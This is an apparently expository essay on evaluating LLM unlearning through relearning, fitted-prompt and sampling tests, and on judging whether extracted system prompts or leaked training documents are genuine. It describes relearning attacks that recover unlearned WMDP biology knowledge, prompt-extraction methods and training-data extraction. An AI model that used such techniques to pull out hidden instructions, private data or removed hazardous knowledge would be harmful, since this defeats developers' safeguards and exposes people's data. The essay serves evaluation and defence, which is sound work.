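In each case, the researchers retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. Most experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The researchers presented the facts as plain sentences during unlearning and as four-option questions during retraining and testing.

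Every method failed on the three sets of real facts. Retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88% of what the original model scored after the same retraining. RMU also failed on the random birthdays, but retraining recovered little accuracy there after the other two methods.

The first version of the study reported that the birthdays came back too. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that a few names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, the result reversed for two of the three methods. They published the correction and explained the error.

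### Recalculating the recovery rate

The 88% is a ratio of raw accuracies. Deeb and Roger define the recovery rate as

$$R = \frac{a_U}{a_O}$$

where $a_U$ is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining and $a_O$ is the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. A model with no knowledge left would still guess about a quarter of the answers. If the original scored 70%, that would be a recovery rate of 36%. To make complete forgetting count as zero, the evaluator has to subtract the guessing floor $g$ from both accuracies:

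$$R_c = \frac{a_U - g}{a_O - g}$$

Deeb and Roger measured the floor for the birthdays by giving the same kind of retraining to a model that had never learned them. Its accuracy was at most 31.2%, equivalent to 49 right answers out of 157. Random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time, and since 31.2% was the highest of many readings, luck could easily account for the excess over 25%. But the researchers also picked the best readings for the other models, so 31.2% is a fairer floor than 25%.

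The paper plots most of the accuracies without printing them, but it gives the figures for one experiment with the birthdays. In that experiment, Deeb and Roger deliberately built a model that hides what it knows. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, which brought accuracy to 98%. Then they froze those layers and used unlearning on the second half, so the information had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. With 98% as the original score, the recovery rates are:

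| Model | Raw ratio | Above 25% | Above 31.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After unlearning (35%) | 36% | 14% | 6% |
| After unlearning and retraining (83%) | 85% | 79% | 78% |
| Never trained on the birthdays, after retraining (31.2%) | 32% | 8% | 0% |

Correcting for guessing lowers a high recovery rate only modestly. For the real facts, a raw rate of 88% becomes 79% if the original model scored 60%. If it scored 70%, which is about as high as the paper's charts go for those datasets, the corrected rate is 81%, so either way most of the information was still in the model.

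Correcting for guessing changes low recovery rates much more than high ones. Deeb and Roger report a recovery rate below 35% for the two methods that worked on the birthdays. If the original model scored about 98%, a rate of 35% means an accuracy of 34%, only three points above a model that never knew the birthdays. The corrected rate is at most about 5%, so these methods left considerably less of the information in the model than the published rate suggests.

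### Whether retraining teaches the answers

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that an evaluator can teach a model the answers during the test and then wrongly conclude that it never forgot them. To demonstrate this risk with TOFU, a dataset about imaginary authors, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each author. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on others.

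After Phi-1.5 learned about some invented authors, its accuracy on questions about others rose significantly. Learning about one invented author shouldn't help with questions about another, and Phi-1.5 had no forgotten knowledge to recover. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model would probably have concluded that unlearning had failed.

The experiment doesn't show what Phi-1.5 learned. Feng and colleagues call the cause "spurious correlations" and suggest that training on some of the imaginary authors may add knowledge about others, which could happen if the authors are similar enough. But the model may also have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions, or how to spot the cues that let Gemma 2 9B get at least 63% without any training. Either skill could have raised the score without adding knowledge about the authors. A comparison model that never learned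 the facts would account for all of these effects together. The evaluator should also keep all the questions about each author on the same side of the split.

Deeb and Roger's birthday control addresses this objection. The model that had never learned the birthdays scored only 31.2% after retraining, and it would have scored well above that if retraining could teach a model the missing birthdays. Re-teaching therefore can't explain the 83% in the hidden-birthdays experiment, and is a poor explanation for the high recovery after RMU.

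They had no such control for the real facts, because any language model good enough to take the test has already been trained on text about famous events. Their other safeguards help less. Choosing independent facts makes re-teaching unlikely but doesn't measure how much occurs. Dividing by the original model's score corrects for multiple-choice practice that helps both models equally. But retraining can improve a model that lacks the facts more than one that already gets most of the answers right, and the division wouldn't remove that difference.

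Two of the three unlearning methods worked on the birthdays, the only dataset whose facts were certainly independent, and all three failed on the other datasets. Re-teaching could produce this pattern. Deeb and Roger suspect instead that the birthdays were easy to remove because the model had learned them in a brief round of fine-tuning, which may change a model only superficially.

Roger wrote about the study in a post, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, and a reader proposed a third explanation, that a model memorizes random facts in isolation and can therefore lose them more cleanly. Roger replied that the exact years of historical events also seem isolated, yet they came back about as easily as the answers to the WMDP and MMLU questions. This also counts against re-teaching, because if related facts had caused the recovery, the years should have come back less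 than the exam answers.

Stronger evidence comes from retraining on material that couldn't contain the answers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned image classifiers on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without those images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the recovered accuracy must have come from something the original training left behind. This experiment has the comparison model that Deeb and Roger lacked for real facts, although language models may behave differently.

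Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model unlearned with RMU scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning on five examples from the retain set, it scored 62.4%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Five examples can't contain the answers to over a thousand questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and even if that were the true guessing floor, the corrected recovery rate would be 89%.

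*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, reports that fine-tuning on school maths problems raised WMDP accuracy for five of six unlearning methods. For one of the five, general knowledge scores rose too, which suggests that the whole model had improved. For the other four, the fine-tuning is unlikely to have retaught the lost knowledge, because maths problems don't teach biology. But multiple-choice accuracy exaggerated the recovery. Only 40–47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine when read, and the rest came with contradictory reasoning or garbled text.

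### How much a prompt can carry

Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that change only the prompt. In these tests, a program searches for a string of tokens that makes an unlearned model answer more questions correctly when placed before each one. One 100-token string raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%.

They estimate that the string could have carried the answers. The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so 100 tokens can hold

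$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

An answer to a four-option question takes 2 bits, so they calculate that correct answers to 55% of 1,300 questions would need $1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1{,}430$ bits.

The second figure is too high, because a guesser gets a quarter of the answers right without any information. If the right option is equally likely to be any of the four, the smallest number of bits per question that allows an accuracy of $a$ is

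$$2 - H(a) - (1-a)\log_2 3$$

where $H(a)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $a$. For 55% accuracy this is 0.29 bits per question, or about 380 bits in total. The string therefore had even more room to spare than Feng and colleagues thought.

Although the string had room for the answers, the program fitted it on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. The program also compared the unlearned model's internal activity with the original model's, which could have given it some more information about those questions. It had no access to the answers to the other 1,260 or so questions, so the model's correct answers to those must have come mostly from its own knowledge, from cues or from luck.

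To support their argument, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorized the answers, then fitted a string to that model using seven questions. When they gave the same string to the ordinary model, which hadn't trained on the test, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or about 177 more correct answers. They took this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge.

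Seven answers amount to 14 bits, far too few to explain 177 more right answers. In theory, the string could also have picked up some information about the rest of the test from the memorizing model. But nobody had tried to make the ordinary model forget any biology, so a simpler explanation is that the string helped it use what it already knew or made it better at exploiting cues. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by fitting a second string directly to the ordinary model. If that string worked equally well, the memorized answers would have had nothing to do with the improvement.

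A fitted prompt can raise a model's score for reasons unrelated to failed unlearning. An evaluator who uses one should give the same prompt to a model that never learned the material, and count only how much more the tested model's score improves.

### Scoring letters and scoring text

The scoring method can matter as much as the prompt. Letter scoring takes the most probable of A, B, C and D as the model's answer, while text scoring is the cloze method that O'Brien and colleagues used. Feng and colleagues found that a fitted prompt brought an unlearned model to 53.9% with letter scoring but only 26.3% with text scoring. Corrected for the 25% expected from guessing, these scores are 39% and 2%.

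Fine-tuning gave a similar contrast, restoring the original model's accuracy with letter scoring but not with text scoring. The difference was clearest for models unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model to make the forget set's text less likely.

Feng and colleagues reasonably conclude that letter scores may overstate how much the model still knows. But a low text score can understate it, so the evaluator should compare the unlearned model with the original in each format.

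The answer format can change which unlearning method seems better. Feng and colleagues also used short fitted prompts, as in the adversarial compression ratio, on 100 questions from each part of WMDP. When the model only had to choose the most probable letter, RMU and NPO both made the right answer slightly harder to elicit. When it had to write the answer out, RMU made the right answer harder to elicit than from the original model, while NPO made it easier.

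Deeb and Roger's test doesn't resolve this, because they retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so their 88% comes from models that could see four options. Written answers would be easy to add for birthdays and historical events, since a program can check a year without a grader.

Written answers can also contain part of a fact the model was meant to forget. Hu and colleagues describe an imaginary TOFU author born on 9 June 1951. A model retrained without that author gave a date in 1971, while their unlearned model answered 25 March 1951. They classed both answers as invented, but the unlearned model got the year right, which a model without the information would seldom do. One example proves little, but an evaluator could score the day, month and year separately across many authors to see whether the unlearned model gets the year right more often than the retrained one.

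### Adding a comparison model

Some evaluations published in 2026 include the controls that earlier ones lacked. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 TOFU questions they were meant to forget, and did the same to a model that had never trained on any of the 400. They then measured the rise in the average probability of the right answer:

| Model | Rise after retraining | Rise beyond the never-trained model |
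|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.05 | 0 |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The retraining itself accounts for a third of the rise after the paper's own method, but very little of the rise after NPO or RMU. All the unlearned models recovered more than the comparison model, so none had fully forgotten the authors.

*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrains every model by the same amount, including some that unlearning had barely changed. Those models gained almost nothing. This rules out a general boost from the retraining, although a model that retains the answers is a weaker control than one that never learned them. A version of the Zephyr model unlearned with RMU gained 28 percentage points from near chance. Another, unlearned with gradient ascent, gained 17 points, but its accuracy on general questions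 also rose from 26% to 55%. Unlearning had broken that model, and retraining partly repaired it. Without the general questions, the repair would have looked like specific hidden knowledge being recovered.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adopts Deeb and Roger's split, which uses 80% of the forget set for retraining and 20% for testing. It reports the highest accuracy a model reaches during retraining, after smoothing the curve. This makes sense for modeling an attacker, who can stop retraining at any point, but the highest of many noisy readings is likely to exceed the floor even if the model knows nothing. The comparison model must therefore also be scored by its highest reading.

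Comparing an unlearned model with only one retrained model may not be enough. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) builds a matched model without the forget set, then rebuilds it to measure how much the results change. For individual facts, the 90th-percentile shift was as large as 0.93 nats, or a factor of about 2.5 in probability. So if an unlearned model makes a fact twice as likely as one retrained model does, two retrained models may differ by just as much. Averages over many facts should be more stable.

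### Running the test

An evaluator combining these controls should start with the facts. Random values are best because nobody can work out one from another, but a program should still check for duplicate names, since a few of them affected the birthday experiment. With real facts, everything about one person or event should go on the same side of the split. The evaluator should also test the questions on a model that never learned the facts and remove any it can guess.

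The comparison model is easy to get for invented facts but difficult to get for real ones. For dangerous biology, the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data could serve as a rough substitute. The Hubble models may be more useful, because some learned inserted biographies during their initial training and have matching models trained without them. Running Deeb and Roger's test on the Hubble models would help show whether the birthdays were easy to remove because they were random or because the model had learned them during fine-tuning.

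The evaluator should then retrain the original, unlearned and never-trained models on the same facts, with the same settings to choose from and the same rule for picking the result. Each model should be tested with both letter answers and written answers, and its general knowledge checked before and after retraining. The evaluator can then calculate the corrected recovery rate $R_c$ separately for each format, using the never-trained model's score after retraining as the floor. With only 157 test questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of up to eight percentage points, so the test is worth repeating with several different splits.

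If the corrected rate is near zero in both formats, this retraining has found no sign of the forgotten facts. Deeb and Roger caution that the facts might still be in the model, since a method that hid each one in a different part of the model could pass the same test.

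## Checking a plausible disclosure when there is no answer key

An evaluator testing unlearning knows the right answers. But when a chatbot prints what looks like its hidden instructions or an internal company document, outsiders usually have no original for comparison. They have to judge from the output and whatever other evidence they can collect.

Developers call the hidden instructions a system prompt. In November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI published their system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not. Even a published prompt can be an incomplete answer key. Anthropic's reportedly leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools, so an evaluator who compared extracted text with it might mistake genuine text for invention.

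### Why repetition is weak evidence

A model can invent a convincing system prompt because these prompts follow a pattern. They often include the names of the assistant and its developer, the date, and an instruction to answer concisely. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) point out that models can write prompts as good as those people write, so an extraction's quality doesn't show that it is genuine. A partial match with the real prompt may not show much either, since anyone could guess that Claude's prompt mentions Claude and Anthropic.

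A natural check is to ask the model again and see whether it gives the same text. With greedy decoding, this adds no evidence, because the model would repeat even an invented text. With sampling, matching answers are stronger evidence if the model rarely repeats its inventions. Suppose each new attempt reproduces a real prompt 90% of the time. If it would reproduce an invented prompt 80% of the time, ten matching attempts multiply the odds that the text is real by only $(0.9/0.8)^{10} \approx 3$. If it would do so 50% of the time, they multiply the odds by more than 350.

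In December 2023, ChatGPT users reported that it identified itself as "gpt-4.5-turbo", a model OpenAI hadn't announced. The Decoder's *Rumors say OpenAI could release GPT-4.5 in December* reports getting the same answer, but follow-up questions about the supposed new model produced only generalities. BGR's *Some ChatGPT Users Claim The Chatbot Identifies As GPT-4.5 Turbo If Asked* describes a failed attempt to reproduce it. ChatGPT claimed to be based on GPT-4 and, when asked for its name in OpenAI's API, gave "text-davinci-004".

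Business Insider's *Did OpenAI just do a stealth launch of a new AI model?* quotes OpenAI employee Will DePue, who called the name a "very weird and oddly consistent hallucination". A second employee argued that OpenAI wouldn't have let a secretly released model reveal its name. Nick Dobos, a former Twitter engineer, suggested that the model had extended a familiar series, since the internet was full of references to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4.

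The model more likely invented the name than leaked it. The supposed leak was one short name that a model could easily guess, and the many users who reported it all got it from the same model, so their reports are not independent evidence. The denials and the vague follow-up answers are not conclusive, because a company might deny a real leak and models often know little about themselves.

### Comparing differently worded requests

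Rewording the request is a better check than repeating it, because an invented prompt may change with the wording while a real one stays the same. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito turned this idea into a confidence score. They gave 11 models prompts from known collections, so they could check every extraction. For most models, they sent 105 differently worded requests per prompt.

They also trained a small separate model on 16,000 extractions from other prompts. It estimates how much of the real prompt an extraction contains, judging by the extractions that the other requests produced. The confidence score for extraction $e_i$ is

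$$P(e_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,f(e_i \mid \pi(e_{j \neq i}))\,\big]$$

where $f$ is the separate model's estimate, $e_{j\neq i}$ are the other extractions, and $\pi$ is a random ordering of them. Averaging over orderings keeps the order from affecting the score. The extraction with the highest score becomes the final guess, which counts as a success if it contains at least 90% of the real prompt's tokens in the right order.

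The researchers report precision, the share of high-confidence guesses that were successes, for six models. Precision was above 90% on all three test collections for five models, and 80% for Alpaca-7B.

The high precision partly reflects how often extraction worked. The final guess succeeded for 68% of prompts on Alpaca-7B and for 83% to 95% on the other ten models. For many of these models, an evaluator who ignored the confidence score and trusted every guess would have been right about nine times in ten.

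The score helped more where extraction often failed. On Alpaca-7B's hardest collection, 54% of all guesses succeeded. If 80% of the high-confidence guesses succeeded, a high score multiplied the odds of success by about 3.5. For a commercial product where one extraction in ten was genuine, the same multiplier would raise the probability from 10% to 28%. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a high score means 90% certainty elsewhere.

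The definition of success also does not penalize added text, so a guess that contained the whole prompt followed by three invented paragraphs would count as a complete success. The reported precision shows that the guess almost certainly contained the real prompt, but not that every sentence in it was real.

Zhang and colleagues usually had nothing to check the prompts they extracted from commercial products against. Claude 3 Sonnet was an exception because Amanda Askell of Anthropic had posted a version of the Claude 3 prompt. The extracted prompt closely resembled it but lacked three sentences, including one about stereotyping, and added one about not being able to open links. Extractions in several languages had the same differences, so the researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt. That is plausible, but a model could also leave out the same sentences every time.

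The extracted date, Wednesday, March 13, 2024, is harder to explain as a guess because the model's knowledge ended in August 2023. If the experiment took place that day, the model almost certainly got the date from real instructions, but that wouldn't show that the sentences around it are also real.

### The "soul document"

In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss was examining Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt on the day the model was released. Some of the model's outputs included a section called "soul_overview". Weiss eventually obtained a document of about 14,000 tokens that described Claude's values and character.

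Weiss knew the section might be made up. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (2025), he explains that Claude models since Claude 4 had tended to invent sections at the start of their system prompts. But this one seemed unusually specific, so he regenerated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark. Other users reported getting matching passages, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Confirms Claude 4.5 'Soul' Text Came From Internal Training Guide*.

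Weiss's repetitions are much stronger evidence than the repeated "gpt-4.5-turbo" because the text was much longer. If the model was sampling, it would reproduce a 1,000-token passage exactly nine times in ten only if the tokens had an average probability of about 99.99%. Models rarely assign probabilities that high when they compose new prose. The consistency therefore suggests that the model had memorized the text or could see it in its prompt. If the responses came from greedy decoding, however, the ten near-identical copies would be very weak evidence.

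Consistency also can't show where a text came from, since a model could memorize a fan's imagined company manual as thoroughly as a real one. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used the document in training, not in the system prompt. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, saw the document but didn't report on it until Anthropic confirmed it.

Askell then confirmed that the text was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, including in supervised learning (training on examples of the desired output). She said the extractions "aren't always completely accurate" but most were "pretty faithful". Anthropic employees had informally called the document the "soul doc", which Askell said Claude had clearly picked up on. An outsider would have had little chance of guessing that nickname, so the section's title was good evidence, but only someone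 inside the company could have known that.

Askell's statement confirms that the document existed, but not that the model reproduced any particular sentence correctly. Ten matching copies could all contain an error that the model makes every time, so anyone who quotes one line as Anthropic's policy is still relying on the model's memory.

Anthropic published a full version, which it calls a constitution, on January 21, 2026. Willison (2026) reports in *Claude's new constitution* that it runs to more than 35,000 tokens, which makes it at least two and a half times as long as Weiss's text. Passages in both are very probably genuine. But Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the document. The model could have invented a passage found only in the extraction, or Anthropic could have cut it later. A passage found only in the constitution could be new, or the model could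 have failed to recall it.

### Ranking the evidence

These cases suggest the following order, from strongest to weakest:

| Evidence | Why it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer confirms or publishes the text | The developer has the original | It may vouch only for the gist, or the text may have changed |
| The text contains a checkable detail that is too specific to guess | A lucky match is very unlikely | The detail may be public, and it doesn't authenticate the rest |
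| Differently worded requests produce the same text | Inventions often vary with the question | Short or predictable inventions may not vary |
| Comparable models don't produce the text | It is less likely to be stock wording | Each model may have its own inventions |
| The same request produces the same text again | Long inventions seldom repeat exactly | Greedy decoding repeats anything |

A long text that a model repeats unchanged when the prompt is reworded can be better evidence than a single checkable detail that is easy to guess, such as the right year. Comparable models are only rough controls, because they differ in more than whether they have the secret. Comparing models also becomes less useful once the text is public, because later models may train on copies of it.

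Confirmation is especially convincing when it embarrasses the developer. In February 2025, users found that xAI's chatbot Grok had instructions to disregard sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) quotes xAI's Igor Babuschkin as saying that the company reverted the prompt as soon as people pointed it out. If Grok had made up the instruction, xAI would have had little reason to admit to it.

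A supposed GPT-5 prompt posted on Reddit in August 2025 was harder to judge. It contained specific rules, such as asking at most one clarifying question, at the start, but a model could plausibly have invented them. Dataconomy's *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* (2025) noted that OpenAI hadn't confirmed the text, which could also have been partial, outdated or planted. OpenAI's documentation described GPT-5 as a system that routes requests, not one fixed script, so there may not have been a single original prompt to match.

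Pasting such a text into a chat and asking the model whether it is genuine doesn't help much. The pasted text is an extreme cue, and a model that says yes may be going along with the suggestion. A yes would be stronger evidence if the model also rejected several realistic forgeries.

### Some models guess much more than others

How much a plausible disclosure is worth also depends on how readily the model guesses. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics that measures this. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines the hallucination rate as

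$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that of the questions OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra didn't answer correctly at maximum effort, it answered 59% wrongly rather than leaving them unanswered. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the same rate as 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate leaves out lucky guesses because they count as correct answers.

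This difference can make one model look far leakier than another that has memorized exactly as much. Suppose two models have each memorized 50 of 1,000 email addresses, and any guess at the others has a 10% chance of being right. One model guesses at 60% of the addresses it doesn't know, and the other at 4%:

| | Guesses at 60% | Guesses at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized addresses given | 50 | 50 |
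| Guessed addresses given | 570 | 38 |
| Lucky guesses | 57 | About 4 |
| Total right answers | 107 | About 54 |
| Share of all addresses given that came from memory | 8% | 57% |

An evaluator who counted right answers would report twice as much leakage from the first model. The last row matters more when there is no answer key, because it shows that an address from the second model is more likely than not memorized, while one from the first is probably invented. The first model would also print 513 wrong addresses, some of which might belong to strangers.

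The evaluator would remove most of this distortion by comparing each model's success on candidates with its success on matched controls. The evaluator could also require both models to answer every question, although the cautious one might still refuse.

A published hallucination rate can't replace these controls, because the rate changes with the questions and settings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15% on the earlier question set and 4% on the current one. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A model that often answers "I don't know" when asked for a historical date may still invent a system prompt.

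An evaluator with API access can test whether a model invents system prompts by supplying their own prompt, or none, and counting how often the model presents made-up instructions as real. An unexpected passage isn't always an invention, because the developer may add hidden instructions. But if the model often produces the same detailed "prompt" whatever the evaluator supplied, getting that text from a commercial product is poor evidence that the product's prompt has leaked.

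## What a chance-level or zero result does not show

Evaluators who guard against lucky guesses can still mistake knowledge for ignorance. A model may hold secret information even if it never produces it or scores no better than chance.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model reveals a secret with probability $p$ on each independent try. The chance that $n$ tries all fail is $(1-p)^n$, so if the secret has a 1% chance of appearing, an evaluator who tries 100 times will miss it 37% of the time. To find the largest rate that remains plausible after $n$ failures, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

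$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the limit when $n$ is small, so the table gives exact values:

| Tries, all failures | Highest plausible success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a 1% leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.004% |

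The limit applies only to what the evaluator sampled. A hundred tries with one prompt give a limit on that prompt's success rate. One try on each of 100 random customer records gives a limit on the average success rate across all records, but if the model recites one record in a thousand perfectly, the sample will miss every such record about 90% of the time. The tries also have to be independent, so repeating a prompt 100 times with greedy decoding counts as one try.

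A chance-level score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge if the test has low statistical power, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect that exists. On 100 four-option questions, a model needs at least 33 right answers to beat random guessing at the usual 5% level. A model that knows a tenth of the answers and guesses the rest will average 32.5, so the test will miss its knowledge about half the time. A test with 1,000 questions would almost never miss it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) notes that it is hard to infer how sensitive real evaluations are, which makes their null results hard to interpret.

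### What the most probable answer hides

Many extraction tests use greedy decoding and give the model one chance to reproduce a text exactly, so a near miss counts as a failure. In their work on probabilistic extraction, Hayes and colleagues measured how much text these tests miss but repeated sampling could reproduce.

Their main experiment used 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-weight model reproduced the endings of 1.3% of the emails, while sampling could in principle reproduce 9.04%. For the 12-billion-weight model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%.

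The higher figures are upper limits that allow any number of tries. The researchers sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, so an ending counts toward the limit if all its tokens are on that list, however improbable the whole ending is. For the smaller model, only 4.4% of endings had a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, though this is still more than three times the greedy rate.

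Luck explains little of this 4.4%. With the same number of tries, the model reproduced 0.3% of 10,000 spam emails that the researchers used as unseen text. Spam isn't a matched control for office email, but the rate of lucky matches for office email would have to be about fifteen times the spam rate to account for the whole result. The 9.04% ceiling has no such comparison.

Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the same collection, but a lower rate under sampling for any given number of tries. Greedy results can even overstate the risk when someone asks only a few times. With the 2.8-billion-weight model, it took about 17 sampled tries for the number of endings with at least an even chance of appearing to match the number that greedy decoding produced in one try.

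Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, counted how many of a training text's last ten tokens a model failed to rank first. Pythia 6.9B ranked all ten first for 10.5% of texts and missed one or two for another 18.7%. They call every text with at least one miss partially memorized, but that label is too broad because it would also fit text the model had never seen. Even a complete match may reflect predictable wording, because the endings are so short.

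### Repeated samples after unlearning

A model that seems to have forgotten something under greedy decoding may reveal it under sampling. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, tested this with 400 TOFU questions about authors that a small Llama model was meant to forget. They drew 200 answers to each question and used a second model to check whether each contained the true answer. Their measure is the expected score of the most revealing of $k$ answers, where $S_j$ is the score of answer $j$:

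$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

Each answer here scores 0 or 1, so leak@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right, averaged over the questions. The table compares several models with one that the researchers retrained without the data about the authors. GradDiff is the gradient difference method, BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO, and RULE is the paper's own method.

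| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers | Points above retrained, 1 answer | Points above retrained, 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% | 11.9 | 26.4 |
| GradDiff | 26.1% | 83.5% | 9.2 | 21.3 |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% | 3.7 | 12.3 |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 62.2% | 0 | 0 |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% | −6.0 | −7.0 |
| RULE with GradDiff | 0.1% | 4.1% | −16.8 | −58.1 |

Leak@k by itself doesn't separate recovered knowledge from extra lucky guesses. The retrained model never saw the data to be forgotten, so it can only have guessed or inferred the answers, yet its score rose from 16.9% to 62.2%. Reisizadeh and colleagues take the rise in leak@k as evidence that current methods achieve only limited forgetting, but to support that conclusion an evaluator has to subtract the retrained model's score.

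After this correction, NPO still seems to leave some knowledge in the model. Its score rose by 54 points and the retrained model's by 45, so guessing could explain about five-sixths of NPO's rise. But NPO's lead over the retrained model grew from 3.7 points to 12.3. On a scale where the retrained model is zero and the original is one, NPO's score went from 0.31 to 0.47. Redrawing the answers for one method typically changed its 128-answer score by less than a point, though a second retrained model might have changed the comparison by more. BLUR-NPO stayed below the retrained model throughout, so its 55.2% is not evidence of surviving knowledge.

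Sampling doesn't always make surviving knowledge easier to see. With greedy decoding, NPO answered 19.0% of the questions correctly and the retrained model 8.3%. With sampling, their average accuracy was 20.5% and 16.8%, so most of the gap disappeared. NPO's average barely changed, but its results on individual questions changed a lot. Its chance of answering correctly rose to 10.7% on questions it had missed with greedy decoding and fell to 62.4% on those it had got right.

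The study's examples from BBC news show how a model can guess an answer it never learned. A model retrained without the relevant articles was asked which bus route would replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel, and at least one of its 64 answers gave the right number, 669. It also correctly stated that hackers had stolen 100 gigabytes of data and that Vodafone planned to cut 11,000 jobs. A number just above 666 and a round number of gigabytes are easy to guess with that many tries.

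The number of answers sampled is also hard to interpret without the decoding settings. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen value. When the researchers set this value to 0.2, leakage on TOFU barely rose as they sampled more answers. At that setting the model often has only one token to choose from, so 128 samples may reveal little more than one would.

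### Memorized text that nobody could extract

Failure to extract a passage is even weaker evidence that a model did not memorize it. Cooper and colleagues measured both memorization and extraction of *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B. They found that 68.5% of the book's text met their threshold for memorization, but only 12.3% had at least a 95% chance of appearing word for word within 100,000 tries. The 12.3% rises to at least 18.7% if up to five tokens in a 50-token passage may differ.

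By the rule of three, a passage needs a probability of about 3 in 100,000 to meet the 100,000-try standard. The memorization threshold is $10^{-21}$. Extracting a passage at that threshold would take about $3 \times 10^{21}$ tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second. More than half the book falls between these two limits. Those passages are too probable to be comparable unseen prose, but too improbable for anyone to extract with this method and number of tries.

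Cooper and colleagues therefore call a passage extractably memorized only if it clears the threshold and the model will almost certainly produce it within a stated number of tries. A publisher worried about what customers might see needs the 12.3% figure, although few customers would try 100,000 times. The 68.5% figure is more relevant to how much of the text the model has memorized. A passage below the threshold may still be memorized, because a different prompt might make it much more probable.

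In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report that exact matching misses near-copies, and that estimating the probability of near-copies by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. Their search method finds a lower limit on that probability using about as much computation as 20 samples, but a lower limit of zero doesn't show that a model can't produce the passage.

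### Refusals and broken answers

A model can also score at chance because it declines to answer or can no longer answer properly. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that a model unlearned with NPO scored 26% on WMDP's biology questions, however many answers they sampled. They then added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", and recorded how often each model chose it:

| Model | Chose "don't know" |
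|---|---|
| Original | 12.4% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 62.5% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 94.2% |

The 26% came from letter scoring, which forces a choice on a model that would otherwise have declined to answer. When the NPO model wrote its own answers, they were often gibberish. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that unlearning had gone too far and disrupted the model's ability to answer.

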